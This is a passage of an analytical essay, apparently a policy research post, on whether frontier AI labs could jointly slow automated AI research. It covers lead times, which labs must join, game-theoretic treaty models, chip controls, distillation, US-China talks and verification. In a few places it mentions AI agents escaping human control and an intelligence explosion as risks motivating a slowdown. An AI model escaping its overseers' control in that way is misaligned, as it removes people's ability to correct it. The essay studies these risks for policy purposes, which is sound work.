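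Converting points into months is also difficult. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models had trailed by 8 points on average, or four months, but at 14 points a year, 8 points would take almost seven months. The two figures can differ because scores rise in jumps, and one strong release can open a gap of several points overnight. The four months also measures how long ago the leaders passed the follower's current level. The formula's g is the time the follower will need to reach the leaders' current level, which is the same only if the follower improves as fast as the leaders did.

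The trailing labs might improve faster than the leaders. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares open and closed models using METR's data on the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by how long the tasks take a person. Open models are about 4.4 months behind, but the length of task they can complete doubles every 3.9 months, compared with every 5.5 months for closed models. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about eleven months even if the leaders didn't slow down.

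Extrapolating trends like this has produced wrong forecasts before. In mid-2026, Doubleword's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (2026) extended a line of best fit through past gaps to predict that the gap would reach zero on about that date. On that day, Raschka measured a gap of 93 days, though on a different index from the same testing company.

### What unreleased models hide

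All of these estimates compare models that outsiders can test. Raschka notes that labs may have reached the same scores earlier in private. At least one lab had an unreleased model that was clearly ahead of the public frontier. In early November, a research system built on an unreleased Anthropic model proved a conjecture in quantum computing that had been open since 2008, according to *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles* (Linford, 2026).

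To correct for this, one can add the time the leader holds a model before release to the public gap, then subtract the time the outsider holds its own. If the public gap is three months, the leader waits two months and the outsider waits two weeks, the true lead is four and a half months. If the public gap were the same but the leader waited four months, as Anthropic did with Mythos, and the outsider released its models immediately, the true lead would be seven months.

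But outsiders also hold models back before release. Google gave partners access to Gemini 4 Argon thirteen days before the public got it. Artificial Analysis had tested Kimi K3.1 Pro by 27 October, eight days before Moonshot released the weights, and Moonshot must have had the model for longer than that. Each lab has to guess what unreleased models its rivals have, so a leader that believes it is three months ahead may be unsure whether it could safely stop for even one month.

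Holding back releases may also lower k, even if the leader continues its research, because rivals cannot query or copy a model they cannot access.

### What changes when AI does the research

Recursive self-improvement breaks the assumption that all labs progress at the same steady speed. Suppose that a lab's rate of progress doubles once its models can automate much of its research, which is roughly the acceleration METR estimated at Anthropic. If the leader crosses this threshold three months before the outsider, then by the time the outsider crosses it, the leader will have made as much progress as used to take six months.

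The leader's advantage in capability has doubled. If the leader stopped now, the outsider would catch up in three months, because it has just crossed the threshold too and is improving faster than before. A leader that relied on the outsider's past speed would expect to have six months.

When outsiders follow the same path as the leaders, only later, automated research makes the lead more valuable but doesn't make it last longer. The lead would last longer if an outsider had too few chips to speed up as much. If its rate of progress rose by only half after the threshold, it would need four months to cover the same distance and would fall further behind for as long as the leader kept advancing.

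General scores are a poor guide to which lab is about to cross the threshold. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa et al., 2026) describes a newer test that treats recursive self-improvement as one of eleven separate subjects. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall, but the paper describes it as bad at software engineering, which is a large part of automated research.

An outsider might also cross the threshold early by using another lab's model. It can rent a leader's coding agent, unless the leader stops selling access to its newest models. It can also download an open-weight model such as Kimi K3.1 Pro and run it on its own chips, and nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have already downloaded.

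Automation also changes k. In Cotra's example, doubling the rate of progress means that algorithms contribute three of every four units, up from one of every two. An outsider that kept pace by borrowing all of its algorithms would then have a k of one quarter, and a three-month lead would gain twelve months. Once the outsider's own models could do the research, it would no longer need to borrow, and k would rise towards 1. The same lead would then gain little more than three months. The leaders would therefore gain much more time from an agreement made before the outsiders had automated their own research.

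## Which labs must join?

Because outsiders limit how much time a slowdown gains, an agreement can gain more only by turning outsiders into members. List the labs in order of how many months they are behind the frontier, and suppose the first m labs on the list slow down together. The fastest outsider is then the next lab on the list, so

time gained by the first m labs ≈ months behind of lab m + 1

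This is a rough lower figure, because an outsider that borrows from the leaders would take longer to catch up.

The table below applies the rule to real labs. xAI was about two months behind in mid-August, so the spring estimate of about five months is out of date. Its Grok 4.6 scored about the same as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and just below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, according to Axios' *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks* (2026). Claude Fable 5 had come out on 9 June. For DeepSeek, the table uses the middle of its range of four to seven months.

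| Lab that joins | Months behind | Fastest lab still outside | Months gained in total | Months added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 0 | OpenAI | 0 | 0 |
| OpenAI | 0 | Google DeepMind and Meta | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.5 | Meta | 1.5 | 0 |
| Meta | 1.5 | xAI | 2 | 0.5 |
| xAI | 2 | Moonshot AI | 3 | 1 |
| Moonshot AI | 3 | DeepSeek | 5.5 | 2.5 |
| DeepSeek | 5.5 | Amazon | 6 | 0.5 |
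| Amazon | 6 | Zhipu AI | 6.5 | 0.5 |

Anthropic and OpenAI could gain six weeks by themselves. Gaining three months would require the five leading American labs. Gaining a year would require every lab less than twelve months behind, which probably means every lab in the table and several others. Alibaba, for example, is likely to be close to DeepSeek, so the last rows are based on the assumption that it joins too.

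The last column can understate how much a lab's membership matters. It shows no gain from adding Google because Meta, still outside the agreement, is just as close behind. But if the other four American labs joined and Google didn't, they would gain 1.5 months instead of 3. The same is true of Meta. Each lab's membership is worth most when all the others have already agreed, so the last one has a reason to hold out for special terms.

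The ranking of labs also changes quickly. In July, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the number of labs with a model scoring 51 or more on its Intelligence Index had risen from two to six in six weeks. Google was not one of the six, so an agreement among only those labs would have left it out. By October, Google was only about six weeks behind the leader.

Other tests rank the labs differently. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) cites a ranking based on people's votes for the better of two models' answers. In March, xAI was second with 1,495 points, behind Anthropic (1,503) and ahead of Google (1,494) and OpenAI (1,481). But at about that time, xAI was months behind on the Epoch Capabilities Index. An agreement would be safer if it set a published threshold, such as a score or an amount of training compute, and covered any lab that crosses it.

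### Why one outsider matters so much

Public goods are benefits that people share whether or not they helped provide them. In *From Weakest-Link to Best-Shot* (1983), the economist Jack Hirshleifer pointed out that the amount of a public good isn't always the sum of individual contributions. Clean air does depend roughly on the sum of what everyone does. If nine of ten similar factories fit filters, the town gets about nine tenths of the benefit. Hirshleifer contrasted this with a low-lying island where each resident builds the sea wall along their own land. The sea comes in over the lowest stretch, so the weakest contributor sets the level of protection for everyone.

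Extra time is mostly a weakest-link good, because one capable lab that carries on can use up most of what the others gain.

This makes free-riding less attractive in one way. An islander who skips the wall gets flooded too, whereas a factory owner who skips the filter still breathes fairly clean air. Similarly, a lab near the frontier that breaks an agreement destroys most of the extra time, including its own share, which should deter it if it values the time more than the lead.

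Even people who all want the same outcome can fail to reach it. In an experiment published in 1990, John Van Huyck, Raymond Battalio and Richard Beil asked each player to choose a number from 1 to 7. Everyone would have earned most if the whole group had chosen 7, but a player who chose a high number earned less if anyone else chose a low one. In every group of 14 to 16 players, the lowest choice soon fell to 1, while most pairs who kept the same partner reached 7. Five labs are closer in size to a pair than to the larger groups, and they can talk to each other, which the players couldn't. But the labs are also competing with each other, and the players weren't.

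### The smallest group that pays its members

Some of the danger adds up across labs. If each lab's automated research carries its own chance of an accident, every lab that slows down makes all of them a little safer, even if others carry on. For problems like this, the economist Thomas Schelling looked for the smallest group whose members would gain by restraining themselves together even if no one else did, in *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (1973).

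Suppose there are seven labs. Each lab that paces gives up 2.5 and provides a benefit of 1 to every lab, itself included. If m labs pace, each of them gets m − 2.5 and each of the others gets m.

| Labs that pace | Each member gets | Each outsider gets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.5 | 1 |
| 2 | −0.5 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 3 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 4 |
| 7 | 4.5 | – |

If nobody paces, everyone gets 0. One or two labs would lose by pacing, so three is the smallest group that pays its members.

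Scott Barrett, an economist who studies treaties, defined an agreement as self-enforcing if no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining (*Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, 1994). A group of three would last because it meets both conditions. If one lab left, the other two would each lose 0.5 by continuing to pace, so they would stop, and the lab that left would drop from 0.5 to 0. An outsider gets 3 by staying out and would get only 1.5 as a fourth member.

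A group of four fails the test. Any member could leave and expect the remaining three to keep pacing, because they would still gain from it. The lab that left would get 3 instead of 1.5. So the agreement stays at three members, although each of the seven labs would get 4.5 if they all paced.

Barrett concluded that agreements like this attract many members mainly when cooperation achieves little. If pacing meant giving up 6.5 in the example, only a group of all seven would benefit its members, and each would gain just 0.5.

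### Where the comparison with climate treaties fails

A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same harm whichever country emits it, so a few willing countries can do some good by cutting emissions and hope that others follow. But a few willing labs may gain no time by pacing. Suppose each month gained is worth 1 to every lab, and each lab that paces still loses 2.5. In the table of real labs, the first four gain at most two months, so pacing would leave them worse off. The first five gain three months, for a net gain of 0.5 each.

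If any of the five left, the others would gain two months at most and give up, so none of them has a reason to leave. Moonshot, the next lab on the list, would get 3 whether it joined or stayed out, because joining would stretch the delay to 5.5 months. In examples like Barrett's, the next lab loses by joining. A weakest-link agreement may therefore hold a larger group together, but any lab near the frontier can prevent it from starting.

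Another difference is that a lab that leaves an agreement might become powerful enough to ignore the labs that stay. A country that leaves a climate treaty saves money but doesn't usually gain that kind of power. In Barrett's model, the remaining members respond to a departure by cutting their own efforts, and the threat of this discourages members from leaving. If the departing lab's AI is already speeding up its research, the other labs may resume their own work too late for the threat to matter.

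Strict environmental rules can push factories into countries that haven't adopted them. *Employee Incentives Make AGI Lab Pauses More Costly* warns that leading researchers at a paused lab may likewise move to one that is still training models, taking inside knowledge and rare skills with them. If such hires helped a lab outside the agreement that was six months behind to work a fifth faster, it would catch up with the paused leaders in five months instead of six. A lab that expects to lose its best researchers also has less reason to pause.

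### Three lists with the same gap

In its June essay, Anthropic wrote that a meaningful slowdown would need "multiple well-resourced labs at or near the frontier, in multiple countries". It didn't name the labs or explain how close to the frontier a lab must be to count. Nolan presumed it meant OpenAI, Google, xAI and Meta, all American companies. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai concluded that both the United States and China would have to take part.

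The essay never uses the word "China", as Goldstein (2026) points out in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. Google DeepMind's base in London might satisfy a literal reading of the condition about multiple countries, but that would do nothing about the labs most likely to overtake a group of American companies.

*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, a proposal from May 2026, suggests a pledge under which researchers would stop work on AI capabilities if enough of their peers at every frontier lab made the same promise. It lists those labs as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. Each lab added to the list gives another group of employees the power to block the pledge.

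Five of the six signatories to the White House accord are the leading American labs in the table. The sixth, Nvidia, sells chips and isn't competing to build the best model. The accord doesn't limit how fast these labs develop AI, but the five are the obvious starting point for an agreement that would.

Moonshot is missing from both lists that name labs and from Nolan's reading of the third. Under the membership rule, an agreement based on any of the three would therefore gain about three months. The two Chinese labs in the pledge add nothing to that gain while Moonshot stays out. Leaving Moonshot out was reasonable in May, because it did not release Kimi K3, which came third on the Artificial Analysis index, until July.

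A commenter on the pledge proposal estimated that Meta and xAI were two to five months behind, and concluded that a year-long pause would need people from xAI. It would also need people from Chinese labs. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, so even at that average gap, Chinese labs would catch up well before a year-long pause by every American lab ended.

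### Would Meta and xAI agree?

Meta has sent mixed signals. In July, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to help develop tools for pacing automated AI research. Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, signed it, according to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, as did its head of alignment and risk, Summer Yue. On the same day, Mark Zuckerberg criticised talk of doom. Two weeks later he published a manifesto promising "superintelligence for everyone", and Meta released an open-weight model small enough to run on a laptop.

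Then in September Zuckerberg came up with the White House accord, which he called "an accord that the whole industry could come to". *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) traced the idea to a conversation at a state dinner the week before. Zuckerberg also circulated the draft, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, helped gather support (Stan, 2026, *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*).

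This shows that Meta is willing to join, and even organise, an agreement with its rivals, but the one it organised has no speed limit. Meta won't want one, because it has been catching up and freezing the ranking now would hurt it more than the leaders. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.3* (2026) gives Meta's best generally available model a score of 61 in September, up from 53 in July and level with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Zhao's signature suggests that some of Meta's senior researchers might accept a slowdown, but Zuckerberg controls the company.

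The July letter drew hundreds of signatures from Anthropic and OpenAI and a substantial number from Meta, but Mowshowitz found xAI "conspicuously missing". In August, Elon Musk promised that the next Grok would "exceed all current models" within about a month. Yet on 12 September he endorsed Amodei's call to pace the frontier, and later that month he and other executives signed the accord (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

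Musk may have changed course, or he may have been willing to support a joint slowdown all along while racing in the meantime. The second explanation is more likely, because in March 2023 he both signed the open letter calling for a six-month pause and incorporated xAI. Neither his endorsement nor the silence of xAI's employees shows what the company would do if a slowdown required it to cancel a training run. It would be risky to count xAI as a member until it promises something more specific.

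### Amazon, Microsoft and the smaller labs

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the White House lunch where the executives agreed the accord, but their companies didn't sign. Their absence from it matters little for a short slowdown. Amazon's best open-weight model is about six months behind, so Amazon would become the fastest outsider only after Moonshot and DeepSeek had joined. Both companies matter more as owners of the data centres that other labs rent.

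Mistral, a French company, is Europe's best-known developer of general-purpose models. It was not among the six labs that had reached 51 on the July index, so a three-month agreement could probably work without it, though a year-long agreement might not.

Newer labs are harder to rank, because they may have few public models to test. Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, said at its launch that its first product would be superintelligence. A lab that kept to such a plan wouldn't appear in any ranking until it was too late to invite it into an agreement. Other young companies look more willing to join. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, and Edward Hughes, chief scientist of Inherent, signed the July letter.

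Small labs would probably take a long time to threaten the leaders on their own. But researchers from paused labs might join them, so a lab that is harmless when the agreement starts could become the fastest lab outside it.

### Could chip suppliers replace a lab's consent?

A lab that refuses to slow down still needs AI chips, and Goldstein argues that nobody could enforce a pause without controlling their supply. Nvidia, AMD and Intel lead the market, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC dominates production. By Goldstein's figures, the world's AI computing capacity has grown by more than 300% a year since 2022. At that rate, a lab that started level with its rivals and received no new chips for a year would end up with about a quarter of their computing capacity.

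Cutting off an outsider's supply of new chips would delay it less than this suggests. Suppose an outsider is three months behind leaders that have stopped, and that chips and better algorithms used to contribute equally to its progress, as in Cotra's example. Without new chips, it would go half as fast and need six months to catch up. But once AI has sped up algorithmic research enough to double overall progress, algorithms supply three quarters of the total, so losing new chips would stretch the three months only to four. Catching up should take longer than that because testing new algorithms also takes computing power, but the outsider would keep all the chips it already had.

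Cloud companies can act faster, since they can stop renting a lab the computers it already uses. That would hurt small labs most. Google designs its own chips and owns its data centres, and xAI has built data centres too. So suppliers have the least power over some of the labs whose membership matters most, although even Google depends on TSMC to manufacture its chips.

Suppliers could also make joining more attractive by denying chips to labs that stay out. The 1987 Montreal Protocol restricted trade in ozone-depleting chemicals with countries that stayed out. Barrett argued in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) that these restrictions helped the treaty succeed where others had failed. In the seven-lab example, an outsider always loses 1.5 by joining, because it gives up 2.5 and gets back 1. If staying out meant losing chips worth more than 1.5, every outsider would join.

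But suppliers would have to give up sales, and they have a collective action problem of their own. If Nvidia refused an order, AMD could take it. Nvidia signed the accord, but none of the accord's four layers involves withholding chips from anyone. TSMC could restrict both companies' supply because it manufactures their chips, but it is unlikely to turn away large customers unless a government forces it to. Relying on suppliers would mean that fewer labs have to agree, but a government would have to agree instead.

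### Would an agreement protect its members from competition?

Smaller labs already have reason to worry about rules the leaders help write. In August, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others agreed with the White House on a voluntary framework that lets the government review frontier models. Fortune (2026) reported that the administration didn't plan to publish it, and that smaller labs were unhappy. Unless a lab can see the thresholds, it can't tell when the framework will apply to it. Secrecy would be worse in a pacing agreement, because the existing members could set the threshold to suit themselves.

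The kind of limit also matters, because a speed limit preserves the labs' ranking, whereas a shared cap on capability, like the one Pachocki proposed, lets them all catch up to the same level. If the leaders stopped at today's frontier, xAI could continue at full speed for about two months before reaching the cap, and Amazon for about six. Their catching up would not reduce the time gained, because the frontier would not move.

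A trailing lab could therefore sign early without slowing down at first, which makes a cap more acceptable to the labs that would lose most from a frozen ranking. The lab would still give up its chance of overtaking the leaders while the cap lasted. Unlike a speed limit, a cap would also leave more labs level when it ended, and in Gan's model, each additional lab makes the race that follows more dangerous.

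## Must Chinese labs join, or can they be held back?

If the five leading American labs slowed down together, Moonshot would probably catch up in three months or a little more. Amodei argued in his September essay that companies in democratic countries can slow down only by the amount of their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party (Bauschard, 2026, *The Race to What?*). If they slowed by more, the Chinese projects could pull ahead.

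But Amodei also wants an extra year or two for safety research. The American labs could gain that much time if Chinese labs joined the slowdown, or if something else held the Chinese labs back and lengthened the American lead. Amodei wants the US government to pursue both, by seeking an agreement with China and restricting its access to chips and American models. He believes the restrictions would "widen America's lead significantly" over the next three to five years, according to Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026).

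### How bad would a Chinese lead be?

Amodei's limit makes sense only if a Chinese lead would be worse than going too fast. He expects Chinese projects to take the alignment risks that American companies are trying to avoid. He also fears that China could use their AI to dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones, even if that AI stayed under control.

Bauschard, who writes about AI and education, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues. But he thinks Amodei asserts the danger more than he demonstrates it. A country with better benchmark scores still needs minerals, factories, energy and trained military units to field drones. Bauschard asks whether an advantage on benchmarks would hold in practice and last beyond the next model release. He also thinks Amodei contradicts himself by warning that AI could escape human control while assuming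 that China's AI would be an obedient weapon. This criticism is weaker, because Amodei treats loss of control and military domination as separate possibilities.

In May, Anthropic published two scenarios for 2028. In one, tighter controls on chips and distillation help democracies gain a commanding lead, and in the other, China is close behind. *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, from the ChinAI newsletter, likens the company's views to religious dogma, held with more confidence than the facts support.

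Other critics think Amodei is too relaxed about China. In *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, Leavy (2026) sides with Trump, who says that whoever wins AI wins. A slowdown that lasted too long would hand China the lead, which Amodei's limit is supposed to prevent. But nobody knows exactly how large the lead is, so a government that believed it was seven months ahead when it was only three could fall behind by accident.

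If Bauschard is right that a brief Chinese lead would do little harm, democracies could delay their AI development by somewhat more than their lead over China. They would find it hardest to accept falling behind just as AI was taking over research, because whoever was ahead then might extend their lead.

### How the chip controls work

Since October 2022, companies have needed a licence from the US Commerce Department to sell China the most powerful AI chips. Under the 2023 version of the rules, a chip's score is the number of operations it performs each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. A score of 4,800 is enough to require a licence. Nvidia's H200 performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores about 15,800.

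The rules also cover chips that foreign factories, including TSMC's, make with American technology. Separate restrictions apply to the machines that make chips. The Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the extreme-ultraviolet machines used to make the most advanced chips, and the Dutch government has long refused to let it sell them to China.

A government can loosen such controls at any time. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, although the chip scores more than three times the threshold. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, as saying that the H200 was still the best chip China could buy in November 2026. Bessent said that Chinese companies had ordered few of them because they were trying to build their own, and guessed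 that the companies were many years behind.

Chinese labs can get around the controls by buying smuggled chips or renting computers in other countries. On 16 November the Commerce Department tightened the rules again, including those for overseas data centres that rent computing power to Chinese customers.

Chinese and American labs have both described chips as China's main constraint. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that the company's problem had never been money but the bans on advanced chips. Anthropic's Tarun Chhabra (2025) told a Senate committee that access to chips and chipmaking tools was the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap. Anthropic would benefit from weaker Chinese competition, but Liang had no obvious reason to exaggerate the effect of the bans.

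### How much computing power does China have?

The United States has about ten times as much computing power as China, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*. Anthropic's figure is 11 times. Jones (2026) points out that this assumes Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, produces only 2–4% as much computing power as Nvidia. Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China* summarises Scott Alexander's estimate that the ratio could be anywhere from 1.7 to 30 times, depending on export controls.

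To convert these ratios roughly into months, suppose that the leaders' computing power quadruples every year, which is close to the growth Goldstein reports for the world as a whole. A lab with a tenth as much computing power then has what the leaders had about 20 months ago. If its algorithms are as good as theirs, and algorithms and computing power contribute equally to progress, it is about 10 months behind overall.

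| American advantage in computing power | Months behind in computing power | Months behind overall, with equally good algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 times | 5 | 2 |
| 10 times | 20 | 10 |
| 30 times | 29 | 15 |

By this estimate, the difference between loose and tight controls is about a year, which is roughly what Amodei wants. But Moonshot is only three months behind, not ten. This may be partly because the ratios compare countries rather than individual labs. American labs use many of their chips to serve customers, and a Chinese lab could devote a larger share of its own to training.

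Chinese labs may also get more out of each chip. Jones cites an April analysis in which Chatham House, a British think tank, calls the focus on hardware outdated because DeepSeek reached nearly the same level through efficient algorithms. This explains well why the gap is smaller than the table predicts, but it's a weaker argument against the controls because American labs can copy an efficient method that DeepSeek publishes and run it on ten times as many chips.

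Automated research could make the controls more powerful. Cotra models algorithmic progress as the square root of labour times computing power. Under this formula, a lab with equally good human researchers but a tenth of the chips makes √(1 × 0.1), or about 32%, as much progress as the leaders. If AI does the research, labour also depends on chips, so the lab makes only √(0.1 × 0.1), or 10%, as much. It could still narrow the gap by borrowing others' methods.

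Timing is a more serious problem for Amodei's plan. He expects the restrictions to widen the lead over three to five years, but the swarm of agents he fears could arrive within one year. New chip controls can't slow Chinese labs much in that time, because the labs would keep the chips they already have. Cutting off their access to rented computers or American models would work faster.

### What distillation contributes

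Distillation, or training on a stronger model's answers, is cheap because the stronger model has already done the work of finding good ones.

DeepSeek measured the benefit of distillation with its own models in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). A mid-sized model trained by trial and error, the method behind the much larger R1, solved 47% of the problems in a mathematics competition. The same model trained on R1's answers instead solved 73%. DeepSeek added that going beyond the frontier would still take stronger base models and more trial-and-error training. Distillation is therefore more useful for catching up than for taking the lead.

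American officials have accused Chinese labs of distilling American models. The White House made the charge in a memo in April, apparently because American companies suspected Chinese developers of collecting answers through thousands of fake accounts, according to Reuters' *White House Accuses China of Industrial-Scale Distilling of AI Models* (2026). On 8 September the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused six Chinese companies of distillation on an "industrial scale". The Next Web reported that DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba were among them.

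ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called the accusation groundless and said that many AI companies use distillation. Distillation is common and isn't illegal in itself, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers from using it to build competing models. The ministry's two replies are somewhat inconsistent, since the second defends the practice that the first seems to deny.

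In November, Reuters quoted an unnamed American official who said that Washington considered distillation the main reason the gap between Chinese and American models had narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told the agency that it was one factor among several. The second view looks more likely, because Kimi K3.1 Pro's top score on the command-line test is hard to explain if Moonshot only copies American models.

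### Would Chinese labs slow down if American labs did?

The blog post *America First* suggests that an agreement among American labs might slow frontier AI development without giving up the American lead, because foreign labs borrow from American ones. Its author calls this speculation and proposes testing it by estimating how much of each foreign release depends on what American models have already shown in public.

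American and Chinese AI companies borrow from each other, according to AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins*, and this keeps all the big ones within about a year of one another. This supports the idea that a slowdown would spread.

However, *America First* also describes a scenario in which American labs hold back public releases while continuing much of their research. This would protect their lead but do little to slow recursive self-improvement.

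Even if Chinese labs slowed down, they would eventually catch up with leaders that had stopped. Amodei told ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, in early 2025 that if the United States and China were level, it would be rational for both to keep going because the technology is so valuable. If he is right, neither country will stop once American labs have paused until their lead is gone. To avoid that, the American labs would need to reach an agreement with China before then or keep part of their lead.

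### What the two governments have agreed

Talks about AI have so far produced ways to exchange information, but no limits on development. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes a mismatch between the delegations at a May 2024 meeting in Geneva. The United States sent technical experts, led by Chhabra, who was then at the White House, and a State Department official, while China sent political and foreign policy officials.

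Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met in Beijing in May 2026 and agreed to resume government talks (Zhu 2026, *Sino-US cooperation on AI on the table*). Before the September talks, the consultant Paul Triolo expected negotiators to try to define a frontier model (Washington Examiner, *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*). A pacing agreement would need such a definition to settle which labs it covered.

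At their September summit, Trump and Xi set up a regular dialogue and a hotline for serious AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for a call, or what each side would tell the other. In November, Bessent said the two governments also expected to exchange methods for testing models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

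The dialogue involves no commitment to slow AI development (*US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026)), but the hotline could still help. Amodei told ChinaTalk that both countries would have strong reasons to keep developing AI unless they saw very strong evidence of danger. If one country's AI agents escaped its control, an honest warning over the hotline might provide some of that evidence.

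Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. They agreed to set up "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), and Bessent said they wanted a human involved in every major military decision. Xi publicly urged the two countries to coordinate on safety and keep AI under human control, while Trump opposed global rules that might constrain it (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)).

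### What Beijing says and what Chinese labs do

Chinese officials have also discussed domestic AI safety measures. The head of the Ministry of State Security called for faster work on a system to prevent and manage AI security risks, ABC News reports. On 3 November, China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to the news site ifeng.

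China already makes companies register many AI services before offering them to the public, but the 2023 rules exempt AI that a company uses only for its own research. Standards that covered training as well as release could fill that gap and so could matter for recursive self-improvement, although they might regulate security or content rather than how fast companies develop AI.

Later in November, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay warning that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called it the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. Because party officials read *Qiushi*, the essay is better evidence of real concern than a remark to foreign reporters, but it doesn't oblige any lab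 to slow down.

Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, also signed safety commitments in December 2024 on matters such as safety teams and testing. In November 2025, the DeepSeek researcher Chen Deli warned that AI could take over most human work within twenty years and said technology companies should act as society's defenders. Two months earlier, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, had described the company's ultimate goal as superintelligence that could improve itself and surpass people.

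None of these statements contains an offer to slow research, and Wu's suggests the opposite. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, a day after the planning agency's announcement. The release shows why rivals shouldn't treat official concern in Beijing as evidence that Chinese labs are holding back. It doesn't prove that Moonshot would reject a slowdown, since Anthropic released its newest model five days later while Amodei was calling for one.

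### Can America restrict China and ask for its help?

Amodei doesn't see a conflict between coordinating with China and restricting exports to it. He wrote in November that the United States should pursue coordination while "holding the line on export controls", and he praised the new hotline. He argued to ChinaTalk that a large lead gives America room to be careful, which neither side has in an equal race.

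Chinese officials and researchers do see a conflict. Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that the commerce ministry called Amodei's September essay further proof that the United States was seeking "technological hegemony in AI". Xiang Ligang, a technology policy observer, told Global Times that Amodei's position was contradictory because he wanted both China's cooperation and a wider lead over it. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University said Amodei was protecting Anthropic from cheaper Chinese models. These critics have interests of their own, and Global Times is a state newspaper, but Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute raised much the same problem. She asked what cooperation on frontier safety would look like if the United States also restricted China's access to frontier computing.

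Amodei's tone may also make an agreement harder. A reader's letter in The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), cites a study in which negative descriptions of an adversary made the public less willing to cooperate against a shared threat. The study didn't cover political leaders, who would make the decision.

The larger problem is that Amodei's controls would stay in place whether or not Chinese labs signed an agreement, so they can slow those labs but give them no reason to sign. The Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions did encourage countries to join, because the restrictions ended for those that joined. In the example of seven labs, an outsider loses 2 from a chip ban and 1.5 from joining, so the ban gives it a reason to join only if joining ends the ban.

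The United States would take a risk by selling China more chips in return for a promise to slow down, because the chips would let China catch up sooner if it broke the promise. In Gan's example of a frozen frontier, the more chips the follower added, the sooner it could reach the leaders' level by cheating.

Renting out computing power might be a safer reward than selling chips, because a cloud company can cut off a customer that breaks an agreement. The November restrictions instead made it harder for Chinese customers to rent chips abroad. Brookings lists the link between the dialogue and the chip controls among the issues negotiators still need to address.

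Widening the lead could also provoke the conflict it is supposed to prevent. Bauschard cites a 2025 report in which FP Analytics warned that if Chinese leaders believed American companies were close to human-level AI, they might move against Taiwan or disrupt the American effort before the advantage became permanent. A slowdown by American labs would make that fear less urgent, but only if Chinese leaders believed the labs had slowed down.

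## How would each lab know that the others had slowed?

A lab that slows down needs evidence that its rivals have slowed too, and very little of that evidence is public. Verification was easier when the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile launchers in 1972. Each could count the other's silos by satellite, because a silo is large, stays in one place and has only one use. A model release is even easier to observe, since anyone can open an account and test it.

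Satellites can photograph data centres, and a centre's electricity use gives a rough idea of how many chips it holds. But the same building can serve customers in the morning and run research agents in the afternoon without looking any different from outside. Labs also do this research before they release anything to the public. A chart that Anthropic published on 4 December includes three unreleased models, from August, September and November. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that the November model scored well above the best one Anthropic had released. In its June essay, Anthropic conceded that public benchmarks can't show how much AI is speeding up AI development, and that measuring this takes direct evidence from inside the companies.

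### How good does detection have to be?

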